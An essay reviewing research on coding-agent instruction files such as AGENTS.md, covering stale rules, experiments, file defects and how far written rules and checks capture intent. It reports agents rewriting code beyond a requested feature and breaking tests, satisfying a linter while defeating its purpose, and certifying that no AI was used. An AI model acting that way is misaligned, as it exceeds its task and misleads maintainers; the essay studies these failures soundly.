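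Yang, He and Zhou recommend enforcing bans and handoffs with controls that the agent can't ignore, such as a check that blocks the merge, a mandatory human review, or a bot that closes pull requests from AI accounts. These work only on contributions that a project can recognise as AI-generated, which is harder when an agent certifies that nobody used AI. The harness could add the name of the model it is running to each pull request, which would prevent an agent from signing as another company's model. Users can also withhold permission to push code or open pull requests, so the agent can prepare a patch but a person has to send it.

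Rules that add a step are easier to enforce, because agents usually comply once somebody points out the omission. OpenAI's Codex Code Review can now check changes against the rules in AGENTS.md and direct the author to the rule behind each finding. Agents in the experiment received similar feedback, but only after the researchers had established that the agent had broken the rule. An automatic reviewer has to find violations itself, so it will miss some and raise some false alarms.

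## When the instruction file and the code disagree

A team that replaces `print` with a logging library throughout its code may forget that CLAUDE.md still tells agents to use `print`. An agent that then adds a feature finds one convention in the file and another in every module it opens. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) tested what agents do in this situation. The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. With one sentence added to the user's own instruction file, they followed the code in 91.4%.

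### The stale-file experiment

Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects, each with three to eight working modules, passing tests, an instruction file and a request for a new feature. Each feature required four or five choices between two conventions, such as `print` or logging. For each choice, the project's code consistently used one convention and the file required the other. They used 16 kinds of choice and, for each kind, varied which convention the file required, so an agent that simply preferred logging would have matched the file in some projects and the code in others.

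Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol attempted each project twice with the extra sentence and twice without it, for 320 unattended runs. A script classified the agents' choices, and Claude Opus 5.5 judged whether each final message mentioned a conflict, without knowing which condition the run came from.

The user-level instruction file, which applies to all of a user's projects, includes a sentence for cases where documentation and code disagree. It instructs the agent to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" and point out each inconsistency in its final reply.

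| | Claude Code, without | Claude Code, with | Codex CLI, without | Codex CLI, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that matched the code | 7.5% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Runs that reported a conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code | 0 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Runs that passed all tests | 80 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 63 of 80 | 80 of 80 |

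Without the sentence, Claude Code matched the outdated file in 86.4% of its choices and Codex in 93.9%. In the identifier experiment, a written rule overrode consistent code almost every time, but that rule included an explicit statement of its priority. The lines in these files were nearly as effective without one.

Claude Code almost always noticed the disagreement. In one final message it listed four modules whose logging and import style "go against CLAUDE.md", treating the file as the standard and the code as the mistake. It followed the file at least half the time on every kind of choice except money and configuration, and Xu and Wu do not explain why those two differed.

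Codex rarely mentioned a conflict, and in 20 runs it changed the existing code to match the file, removing a median of 198 lines from nine files. The project's original tests failed in 17 of those runs. In one project, Codex replaced `Column`, a fixed set of named values, with plain text constants, so the tests could no longer import `Column`. The researchers restored the original tests before running them, so some of these projects may have passed the tests that Codex had updated. But the user had asked only for a new feature, and any other program that relied on `Column` would also have stopped working.

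The perfect reporting score with the sentence doesn't show that the messages named every conflict. Each project had four or five, and Opus 5.5 recorded only whether a message named at least one. Xu and Wu suggest that teams use these messages to correct their files, but a team that does so could still miss some outdated lines.

### Why a written rule outweighs the code

Xu and Wu attribute the result to how harnesses deliver the instruction file and the code. The file reaches the model in a user message, and the code reaches it as tool output. Developers train models to give tool output less authority, so that malicious text in a web page cannot redirect an agent. Claude Code also introduces instruction files with a notice that they "OVERRIDE any default behavior". That notice can't be essential, because Codex doesn't use it and followed the file even more often.

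The effect of the sentence fits this explanation but doesn't confirm it, since a model that follows whichever instruction is most specific would respond the same way. A better test would deliver the same outdated rule once as an instruction and once as tool output. *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) came close to the second condition by putting ten rules in an ordinary project file, STYLE.md, which the agents presumably had to open with a tool. In all 39 trials, the agents followed STYLE.md over contradicting code on every contested choice. The tasks seem to have told the agents to read the file, which may have given it the user's authority. Even so, the way harnesses deliver instruction files is probably not the whole explanation.

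The agents followed STYLE.md over the existing code even when STYLE.md required the worse practice. The existing code used whole cents, but the agents divided amounts of money as floating-point numbers, which can introduce rounding errors.

Mohammadi and colleagues then measured how a wrong file affects agents' choices. The agents made the better choice every time when the file and the code both supported it, 33% of the time when they had only the code, and never when the file required the worse option. The researchers conclude that deleting an outdated convention file is better than keeping it.

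That holds for the file in the experiment, where every contested rule was wrong, but most real files also contain rules that are still right. By these figures, a correct rule raises the share of better choices from 33% to 100%, and a wrong one lowers it to zero. If all rules matter equally and don't affect one another, deleting a file would help only if more than about two-thirds of its rules were wrong. Correcting the wrong rules is better than keeping the file as it is or deleting it, if somebody can find them.

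### Outdated rule or unfinished migration

Suppose the to-do application's AGENTS.md requires string identifiers, but all six endpoints return numbers.

The service may have started with string identifiers, which a developer recorded in AGENTS.md in March. In June the team switched every endpoint to numeric identifiers because a new mobile app expected them, but nobody updated the file. A new endpoint should therefore return a numeric identifier, and an agent with Xu and Wu's sentence would get this right.

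But the endpoints may instead have always returned numbers. In June the team learned that its identifiers would soon be too large for JavaScript to represent exactly, so it decided to move to strings and wrote the rule before converting anything. A new endpoint should now return a string. With the sentence in place, an agent would probably write one that returns a number. The team would then have a seventh endpoint to convert, and a bug once the identifiers grow.

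An agent that compares only the current file with the current code cannot tell these cases apart, because the file and the code are the same in both. As Mohammadi and colleagues point out, nothing marks whether a migration rule or the old code is current. Nothing marked this in the stale-file experiment's projects either. If their instruction files had announced migrations, the 90.1% would have been the agents' success rate, and the sentence would have cut it to below 10%. Xu and Wu did not test this, because they limit their study to cases where the file is outdated.

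The project's Git history can often settle the question. If the rule is outdated, the endpoints did return strings in March, but if the migration has yet to start, no version ever did. *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) uses a similar check. Its checker extracts names of functions, files and other code elements from an instruction file, then looks for them in the current code and in the code as it was when someone first committed the file. It flags a name as stale if only the older code contains it. It discards names missing from both versions, which would include anything a planned migration has yet to introduce.

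Commit dates alone can mislead. If a developer in a hurry adds another number endpoint in July, the newest code contradicts an older rule that still applies. A commit that only reformats AGENTS.md can also make every line in it look recent. Once a migration is under way, it helps to check which endpoints follow the rule. If the team changed those endpoints most recently, the code is probably moving towards the rule, and if they are the oldest, it is probably moving away.

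If a rule states its reason, the agent doesn't have to work this out. The team could write: "Return identifiers as strings in new endpoints. Existing ones still return numbers, and we are converting them because the identifiers will outgrow JavaScript's limit." An agent that reads this and then finds six endpoints returning numbers already knows why they differ from the rule. The open-source project SuperClaude does something similar in its instruction file, where the heading for a planned plugin system includes the words "Not Yet Available". However, a rule that explains the migration would still contradict the sentence in the user-level file, and Xu and Wu did not test which of the two an agent would follow.

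Sometimes code that breaks a rule is wrong. *ContextCov* found thousands of probable violations of documented rules in 12 well-known projects, and those rules were not necessarily out of date. Lopopolo (2026) describes in *Harness engineering* a team at OpenAI that had Codex write an entire product. Codex copied existing patterns, including poor ones, so the team wrote down "golden principles" and had agents regularly find and rewrite code that departed from them. An agent told to follow the existing code over the written principles would preserve the patterns the team was trying to remove.

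Xu and Wu distinguish rules for the agent, such as running the tests before a commit, from descriptions of the code, which the agent can check. They recommend training models to check them. But an agent often can't tell from an instruction's wording which kind it is. "Use `print`" is phrased as a command but may only describe how the code once looked, and "return identifiers as strings" could be a description or a decision about the future. If the to-do application's file has a rule against showing one user's tasks to another and the existing endpoints don't check who is asking, the agent should follow the file. The sentence covers only "conventions", so it shouldn't apply here, but the agent has to recognise that.

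The researchers also suggest that harness makers put the same precedence rule in the system prompt. This would help users who don't know that their files are outdated, but it would also rank the rule above every project's own file, which could make migrations harder. A more cautious version would tell the agent to follow the code unless the file or the project's history shows that the team is moving away from it, and to report the conflict either way. Nobody appears to have tested this version. Reporting the conflict would help in both of the to-do application's cases, because the developer could then correct whichever source is wrong.

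### How common the defects are

Even well-maintained projects have outdated instructions. Xu and Wu found that Supabase, a database platform, moved its dashboard to version 19 of the React library but took 13 days to correct a file that listed version 18 and instructed agents to skip the newer patterns. For 24 days, an AGENTS.md file in OpenAI's Codex repository instructed agents to update a document that no longer existed.

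Treude and Baltes ran their checker on 356 public repositories and flagged at least one stale reference in 23.0% of them. The affected repositories typically had only one, and 1.27% of the references the checker could verify were stale. One of the researchers inspected 50 of the flagged references and confirmed 32, or 64%, so the 23.0% includes some false alarms. That figure also leaves out references that developers added after the first commit, and conventions that don't name anything in the code.

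*When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) notes that an outdated convention leads to worse code, so a developer can find the harm by checking the code. The harm from an outdated command or path is harder to spot if the agent works around the problem and still produces good code, because the harm is then the extra work.

*Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (dos Santos, Costa and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest catalogue of defects. It lists six "smells", programmers' slang for signs of a likely problem, which the researchers derived from 14 articles and guides by companies and practitioners. They then looked for these smells in the instruction files of 100 popular open-source projects. They used fixed thresholds to detect two of the smells. For the other four, a language model flagged possible cases and one of the researchers reviewed them.

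| Smell | What it means | Files flagged | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lint Leakage | Repeats rules that a linter or formatter already checks | 62 | 58 |
| Context Bloat | Has 200 lines or more | 42 | not reviewed |
| Skill Leakage | Includes instructions for rare tasks that belong in a separate file | 35 | 29 |
| Conflicting Instructions | Contains rules that contradict each other | 28 | 16 |
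| Init Fossilization | Has never changed since its first commit | 24 | not reviewed |
| Blind Reference | Points to a document without explaining what it is for | 16 | 14 |

Dos Santos and colleagues report at least one smell in 91 of the 100 files. That figure may be slightly too high, because their total of 207 smells includes the 24 that the review rejected. It also doesn't show that 91 files mislead agents, because the catalogue reflects practitioners' advice and the researchers didn't test whether the smells affect an agent's work. McMillan, for example, found no effect of file length on compliance with a simple rule.

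One of the 16 confirmed contradictions is in Inkline, a library of interface components. One instruction in its file is to put components in `packages/ui/components`, and another is to create each new one in `packages/components`. If only one of these folders holds the existing components, an agent can tell from the code which instruction to follow. Xu and Wu's sentence would probably work well here. The 100 files could contain more than 16 contradictions, since the researcher reviewed only those that the model had flagged.

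"Init Fossilization" takes its name from `/init`, a command that has the agent inspect a repository and write its first instruction file. The smell occurs when nobody revises that file. Dos Santos and colleagues counted every file with a single commit, which doesn't establish that an agent wrote it or that anything in it is wrong. A developer's short, accurate file would count too. All 24 projects had further commits after the file appeared, and two had more than 1,500, so the code could easily have changed since the file was written.

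Companies may neglect their files more than popular open-source projects do. In *A Few Pages of Markdown*, Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) found that 73.8% of the AI configuration files in private company repositories had never changed after their first commit. Their count also covers reusable commands and definitions of specialised agents, which may need fewer changes than a general instruction file. Xu and Wu cite the 73.8% figure as evidence that most instruction files are never updated. That doesn't seem to be true in open-source projects, because 76 of the 100 files in the smell study had changed, and so had most of the files Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues examined. But frequent edits don't keep a file accurate if developers mainly add rules. Projects that use several agents may also have to maintain several files, as *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction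 Files* (2026) points out, and each can go out of date separately.

### Rules that agents write

Agents increasingly maintain these files themselves. Sharma examined the history of the instruction files in GitHub's 100 most-starred repositories, 52 of which have such files, and counted a commit as AI-written if an agent's account made it or its message named an AI co-author. By this measure, agents wrote 393 of the 2,573 commits, or 15.3%. One project, garrytan/gstack, accounts for 101 of the 393. When that project is excluded, the agents' share is 6% in the final quarter of 2025, 8% to 12% in each of the next three quarters, and 22% from the start of October to 27 November 2026.

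The true shares are higher because many developers don't disclose an agent's help. Some of the increase could also come from more frequent disclosure. Claude Code adds a co-author line by default and some other tools don't, so a shift towards Claude Code would raise the count even if agents wrote no more of the rules than before.

OpenAI removed the agent guidance from its Codex repository in September. Sharma gives no reason for the removal, so it isn't evidence that OpenAI considered those rules outdated or badly written.

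An AI-written commit can still record a person's wish. Lopopolo's team, for example, had Codex write documentation based on reviewers' comments. According to a survey cited in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026), developers change their rules mainly to correct an agent's errors. A rule that began as a correction is good evidence of what someone wants, even if an AI wrote it, because the person saw what the agent did and rejected it. But the model may have written a broader rule than the person asked for, as usually happened with the code-review rules that Asada and colleagues traced.

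A rule that comes from `/init` is much weaker evidence. Codex's prompt for this command asks the agent to summarise the project's structure, commands and naming conventions, among other things. These rules describe the code, so they reveal no more about the developers' wishes than the code does. If agents also wrote the code, a rule may not reflect anyone's preference. With no endpoints to copy, the agents in the identifier experiment returned identifiers as numbers. One agent could build the to-do service that way, and another could run `/init` and record "return identifiers as numbers". If the developers later converted the endpoints to strings but overlooked that line, new agents would probably go back to numbers, replacing the developers' choice with a model's default.

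A person's approval makes a rule better evidence, but how much better depends on how carefully they read it. On Lopopolo's team, reviewers could skip pull requests, and most of the regular cleanup changes took less than a minute to review. The team also had an agent look for documentation that no longer matched the code and propose corrections. This can catch outdated rules that nobody has noticed, but an agent that assumes the code is right might propose deleting the plan for a migration that hasn't started.

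The commit's author is therefore a poor guide to whose preference a rule records, especially since a developer can commit an agent's text under their own name. A link to the review comment behind the rule, or a sentence on who decided it and why, would be more useful. An agent can add either when it writes the rule. If the code later contradicts the rule, another agent can check whether the reason still applies.

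## Whether writing intent down closes the gap or moves it

A rule that includes its reason is easier to apply later, but somebody first has to put what they want into words. Suppose the owner of the to-do application asks an agent to add an endpoint that imports appointments from an online calendar. The agent's code catches every error and returns an empty list, so when the calendar service goes down one morning, users see a day with no appointments. The owner tells the agent to "handle errors the way we do".

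Anyone on the team would know roughly what that means, but the team handles errors in two ways. The application's endpoints let an unexpected error through to a central handler, which logs it and reports the failure to the user. If an email address doesn't work during the nightly reminder job, the job logs the failure and carries on so that the other users still get their reminders.

### From the wish to a rule

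The owner adds a line to AGENTS.md: "Never swallow exceptions." Swallowing an exception means catching an error that would otherwise interrupt the program and continuing as if nothing had happened. The line settles the case that prompted it, because an agent that obeys it won't return an empty list when the calendar service is down.

But it leaves out most of what the owner wants. The owner also wants error messages that people who don't program can understand, and logs that never contain the text of anyone's tasks. The owner didn't think of either because no agent had got them wrong yet.

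The wording also raises new questions. Plenty of good code catches an error and carries on. For example, a Python program may check whether a user typed a number by trying to convert the text and catching the error if that fails. An agent that takes "never" literally would avoid this. Another agent might log the calendar error, return an empty list anyway, and treat the rule as satisfied because it logged the error.

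The line also doesn't limit where it applies. An agent tidying up the reminder job might remove the code that lets it continue after a failure, and the first bad address would then stop everyone else's reminders. If someone later asks for an import that "skips entries it can't read", the agent has to decide whether the request overrides the rule.

So the owner tries again, writing, "In endpoints, let unexpected errors reach the central handler, which logs them and notifies the user. Catch an error only where the code can recover from it. In the reminder job, log each failure and carry on, so that other users still get their reminders."

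This version protects the reminder job and gives a reason, something existing code rarely gives. It still requires judgement, since showing yesterday's copy of the calendar may or may not count as recovering. It also describes a particular handler, so if the team replaces it, somebody has to update the file or agents will follow an outdated rule.

### The argument that the gap only moves

The agent now has to guess what "recover" means instead of what the owner wanted, and the team has a text to maintain, so the owner may seem to have gained nothing. On the strong version of this view, writing preferences down never shrinks the specification gap and only moves the uncertainty into the rule's wording, scope, priority and upkeep.

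The best-known argument for something like this is in Naur's *Programming as Theory Building* (1985). He held that the main product of programming is the understanding programmers build up, which he called a theory, and that code and documentation are secondary.

One of Naur's examples is a compiler that a second group of programmers wanted to extend to a slightly larger language. They had the annotated code, full documentation and advice from the group that wrote it. Even so, in several major cases they proposed patches that ignored facilities the documentation discussed at length and would have ruined the design. The original programmers saw the problem immediately and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without the original group's advice. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but their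 additions had made it useless.

Naur lists three things that programmers know and documentation can't fully convey: how the program relates to the world it serves, why each part is as it is, and how best to fit in a new demand. The third requires seeing which existing feature the demand resembles. Naur compares this to recognising a face or a tune, which people don't do by checking criteria. More rules wouldn't solve the problem, because people can follow a rule well or badly. If following it well required a second rule, that one would require a third, without end. If the owner defined "recover", for example, the definition would contain words that also need interpreting.

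*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) reaches a related conclusion from law and economics. The paper discusses reward functions, the scores that researchers use to train AI systems, but its explanations for gaps in contracts also apply to instruction files. People who draft a contract overlook some situations, as the owner overlooked the reminder job. They foresee others but don't think them worth the effort of covering. Some terms are too hard to describe or verify, such as a requirement that error messages be helpful. People also sometimes leave a question open on purpose because they expect to know more later.

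Contracts still work because much of what they require comes from outside the text. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker whose contract pays for each box carried across a room and doesn't mention the vase that later appears in the way. The worker walks around it, since breaking it could mean paying for the damage, losing future work or feeling ashamed. A robot whose reward depends only on the boxes would ignore the vase. They don't think listing the missing norms would solve this, because norms depend too much on context. If the boxes hold equipment that injured people urgently need, for example, nobody may care about the vase. They argue that an AI system must instead be able to work out what the people around it would consider wrong.

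Some programmers make a similar argument about specifications from which an agent is meant to build an entire program. Gabriella Gonzalez argues in *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026) that a text precise enough to reliably produce a working program must become code or something close to it, so writing it saves no work. The main example is Symphony, an OpenAI program that manages coding agents. OpenAI publishes a specification for it and invites people to have an agent build their own version. The specification lists database fields, gives a formula for the delay between retries and includes some actual code. Gonzalez had Claude Code build Symphony from it in Haskell, a less common language. The result had several bugs, and even when it ran without error messages, it made no progress on a request to create an empty repository.

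One attempt is weak evidence about how often this fails. The specification was also only a sixth as long as OpenAI's own implementation. But Gonzalez's point about effort doesn't depend on that attempt. If the owner of the to-do application tried to specify how to handle every possible error in AGENTS.md, they would end up writing the error handling themselves.

### What a written rule still achieves

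Hillel Wayne replies to this line of argument in *A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code*. Wayne argues that a specification corresponds to a set of acceptable programs, and code is a single program in that set. A request for a tool that converts miles to kilometres allows a website, a phone app and much else. Adding that it should be a text box on a website rules out most of these. The person writing the specification can stop adding detail once any reasonable program that remains would satisfy them, even if there are still thousands.

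By this standard, the owner doesn't have to say exactly what counts as recovering. If they would be happy with either an error message or yesterday's calendar with a clear warning, the rule only has to exclude the empty list, and the agent can choose between the other two.

A smaller set is an improvement only if the rule mostly excludes programs the owner doesn't want. "Never swallow exceptions" also excluded the correct behaviour of the reminder job. The strong claim is therefore a prediction that the mistakes a rule causes will offset those it prevents. That prediction failed in the identifier experiment, where no run succeeded without the written rule and nearly all did with it. The experiment covered a narrow choice and left out the work of keeping rules current, which can be considerable because agents tend to follow outdated rules too. Still, it shows that for some preferences a written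 sentence closes most of the gap.

*Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) goes further than Wayne and treats a 926-word specification, rather than the code, as the thing to preserve. It recommends regarding any behaviour the specification doesn't describe as intentionally undefined. That works if the author doesn't care what happens there, but the owner of the to-do application cares what goes into the logs and merely forgot to mention it. The paper also suggests giving the specification to two engineers or models and comparing the results, because differences expose ambiguity. Agreement is harder to interpret, because the agents in the identifier experiment shared almost all their defaults, so two agents could easily agree on one that the owner dislikes.

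A rule also doesn't have to be right the first time. Brooker (2025), in *On the success of ‘natural language programming’*, points out that people have always specified programs in ordinary language, and that this works because they discuss what they mean. A programmer asks whether "daily average" means the mean or the median, and the customer answers. Brooker regards such exchanges as the normal way to arrive at a specification, and notes that people can then refer back to what they agreed. Once the owner has written down the rule on errors, "handle errors the way we do" is a much clearer instruction because the agent can look up the rule. A colleague who thinks the reminder job should stop after a hundred failures can also propose a change to the text, which is harder to do when the rule is only in the owner's head.

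Naur's compiler case fits this better than it fits the strong claim. The original programmers could not put their whole understanding into the documentation, but they could explain what was wrong with a particular proposal and what to do instead. Naur's regress shows that a reader needs some skill that rules can't supply, but not that a coding agent lacks it.

In *Programming (with AI agents) as theory building*, Goedecke argues that agents do have some of this skill, since their logs are full of hypotheses about how a system works and attempts to test them. But they lose this understanding when a session ends and have to rebuild it in the next one. An instruction file can shorten that work without replacing it. Goedecke estimates that only about 10% of agents' output ends up in the finished work. Most of the rest doesn't match Goedecke's own understanding of the system, so much of the selection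 still depends on a person's theory.

The agent also has sources other than the file. *Holding A Theory* disputes Naur's claim that the theory exists only in programmers' minds, and argues that it also exists in organisations, source files, documentation and running systems. Thorsten Ball suggests in *Do you know how it should work?* that the knowledge an agent needs may be in the codebase or in the model's training data, and that anything in neither has to go into the prompt. For the calendar import, an agent probably knows from training that hiding errors is bad practice, and it can see the central handler in the other endpoints. But code is a poor guide to what a team avoids. If no endpoint has ever logged the text of a task, the agent can't tell whether the team forbids this or never had a reason to do it.

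Older records may help with such cases. *thoughts on coding agents* argues that agents can read every review comment, closed issue and old design document, and find patterns that nobody wrote up. An agent could recover a privacy discussion from two years ago this way, but not a preference that nobody expressed. It may also turn a passing remark into a broader rule than its author intended, as a model often did when extracting rules from code reviews.

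General norms can also mislead an agent. A language model has been trained on a great deal of text about how people treat other people's belongings, so it starts with far more information about norms than the box-carrying robot. But the general norm against swallowing errors might lead it to "fix" the reminder job. It has to recognise that this project has a good reason to depart from that norm, which is the ability Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield were asking for.

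Sometimes users have no settled preference to write down. *Specifications Don't Exist*, from Galois, a company that uses mathematical methods to verify software, describes its staff asking clients whether a system should allow a certain behaviour. A typical answer is that the client hasn't thought about that situation.

Concrete examples can make such questions easier to answer. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes TiCoder, which generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which they give different results, and asks the user which result is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code they evaluated correctly rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder. The tasks were small benchmark problems, but the method would suit the calendar import. An agent could ask, "If the calendar service is down, should users see an error or yesterday's appointments?"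 The owner can answer that in a few seconds, even if they have never had a policy on error recovery.

### Turning the rule into a check

Agents may still ignore a well-written rule, so the owner might prefer an enforced check. *Editing Agent Instructions*, a guide for contributors to vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, recommends first testing whether agents already behave correctly without the proposed rule. After a one-off incident, it recommends a linter rule, an automated check or a test over another line of instructions. The failed calendar import was a one-off incident, so on this advice the owner should have started with a test.

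verl-omni's *Editing Agent Instructions* repeats most of this guidance, which reached the project by way of another one called verl. Other maintainers evidently find the advice sensible, although neither document reports whether it improves agents' work. Addy Osmani makes a related suggestion in *Stop Using /init for AGENTS.md* (2026), which is to treat the file as a list of problems in the codebase that nobody has fixed yet. The owner could, for instance, change the code that contacts the calendar service so that every endpoint gets the right error handling automatically, and then delete part of the rule.

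The table shows how the usual kinds of check might apply to the calendar import.

| Check | What it could enforce | What it would still let through |
|---|---|---|
| Linter | Endpoint code that catches an error must log it or raise it again | Code that logs the error and returns an empty list |
| Test | If a simulated calendar service refuses the connection, the import must report an error | Code that reports a refused connection but returns an empty list after a timeout |
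| Hook | When the agent finishes, the harness runs the linter and the tests and returns any failures to it | Anything that the linter and the tests miss |
| Permission rule | The agent can't edit the central handler or the linter's settings | Bad error handling in any file that the agent may edit |

An agent can therefore satisfy a check and defeat its purpose without meaning to. When the linter rejects the original import, the smallest fix is one line that writes the error to the log. The import then passes, but users still see a day with no appointments. The owner wanted users to know about failures, but the linter tests only whether the code logs the error or passes it on.

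Lahiri describes two properties that help identify such problems. A specification is sound if it accepts correct behaviour and complete if it rejects incorrect behaviour. One specification in the article was for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required the result to contain only elements that appear in both lists, with no duplicates. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but it was sound and incomplete, because a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

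The owner's linter rule is incomplete for a similar reason, and it would also reject acceptable code, such as an endpoint that catches an error to find out whether the user typed a number. The team would need a way to allow exceptions, such as a comment that turns off the linter for one line. An agent can write that comment too, so the team has to decide who may grant an exception, much as it did with the written rule.

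Tests also often don't reach the code that handles errors. Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, ran the tests of open-source projects on code that agents had contributed. In blocks that try an operation and catch its errors, the tests missed 81% of the new lines in Python and 86% in Java, though the Java figure rests on only 43 lines. Agents also changed no tests in about half of the pull requests that changed the code under test. Even when a test runs a line, it may not check the result. Passing every test can therefore be almost no evidence that a project handles errors as its owner wants.

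Some preferences suit automated checks much better than others. In *ContextCov*, Sharma uses the instruction file of Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, as an example. The file forbids the command `npm run compile`, which a program can intercept before it runs. The file also has a rule about brackets in short functions, which a program can check by analysing the code's structure, and it restricts which folders may contain new files. But another rule forbids developers from using one component's stored settings as a shortcut for changing that component. Checking this requires understanding what the code is for, so Sharma has a language model check for violations and issue a warning instead of blocking the change.

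The developer guide *agent instructions* makes the same distinction, recommending a script for anything a fixed rule can decide and prose for anything that needs interpretation, because "you can't lint intent". A team can't lint the whole intention, but it can often check part of it. Lahiri reports that conditions written by language models caught one in eight real bugs in a collection of Java projects, without anyone having to specify the complete programs.

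A team also has to verify its checks, since about three in ten of the accepted scripts in *Do They Do as They Are Told?* were based on a misreading of their instruction. What happens after a check fails matters too. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* distinguishes an effective gate from an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the code goes ahead anyway. If the linter only prints a warning that nobody reads, the owner has just added another written rule in a different place.

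Checks can make the unmeasured part of the work worse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite a result by the economists Bengt Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom about workers who have several tasks, only some of which are easy to measure. If teachers' pay depends on test scores, they may spend more time on test practice and less on creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can be better. A coding agent isn't paid, and its time isn't scarce in the same way. But if a hook keeps returning its work until the linter passes, the agent has a clear target for logging and none for helpful messages. The owner can reduce this risk by writing the reason for the check next to it and having someone read a few of the messages.

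### One file for agents with different jobs

In *I don't want AGENTS.md*, Almir Sarajčić (2026), who develops a tool called Kogen, objects to shared instruction files altogether. Sarajčić argues that a planning agent should question the request, an implementation agent should carry out the agreed plan, and a reviewing agent should look for what the implementation agent missed. If all three read the same instructions, the reviewing agent takes on the implementation agent's view of the task. With the rule on errors, a reviewing agent might confirm that the import uses the central handler without checking whether a user could understand the message.

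Sarajčić's remedy is to give each role separate instructions and to enforce any rule that must hold for everyone. Some projects already split their instruction files. GitLab's *AI agent instruction files for documentation* describes separate files for writing, editing and reviewing documentation. vLLM divides its instructions by subject, with a short AGENTS.md for the whole project and longer guides for particular areas. Separate guides for endpoints and background jobs would have kept the first version of the owner's rule away from the reminder job, but a builder and a reviewer working on the same endpoint would still read the same text.

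Scoped files address much of the objection, but someone has to decide where each rule belongs, and the harness has to load the right file at the right time. Copies of a rule can also become inconsistent. GitLab deals with this by treating its style guide as the only authoritative source, so people change a standard by editing the guide.

Even agents with the same job may read a text differently. *Specification Portability Across LLM Development Agents* (2026) compared specifications that different agents wrote for software migration, one of about 1,597 lines and another of about 193. The longer one didn't consistently lead to better programs. The paper therefore distinguishes how complete a specification is from how well a given agent can interpret it. A team that switches agents may find new gaps in a file it hasn't changed.

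### How much of the claim survives

Writing intent down can narrow the gap as well as move it. A rule about identifiers, a ban on one command or a test for one kind of failure can remove a recurring mistake with little effort, and the problems it introduces are often smaller than the one it solves. The owner of the to-do application is better off with the second version of the rule and a test than with "the way we do" alone.

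Neither a rule nor a check can establish that it captures what its author wants, so someone who knows its purpose has to judge the cases its author didn't foresee. Lahiri similarly argues that the user is the only final authority on a specification. Writing a preference down spares the owner from repeating it in every session, but they still have to notice when the text no longer fits.

Chad Fowler, who answers Gonzalez in *When Does a Specification Become a Program?* (2026), thinks people's time is better spent deciding which facts are authoritative, while agents can compare code with rules, propose tests and flag disagreements. His example is a database query that became very slow, so someone added an odd instruction to use a particular index. An agent that rewrites the service might remove the instruction as clutter. A team could write a rule to keep it, but a better rule would require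 the query to finish within 100 milliseconds under realistic conditions, because that is what the team learned and a program can test it.

The owner could treat the calendar import the same way and write, "Users must be able to tell a failed import from an empty calendar." That leaves the agent free to choose how to handle the error, and it explains why an empty list is wrong. Tests can cover a refused connection, a timeout and an unreadable reply, but a person still has to find out whether users understand the message.
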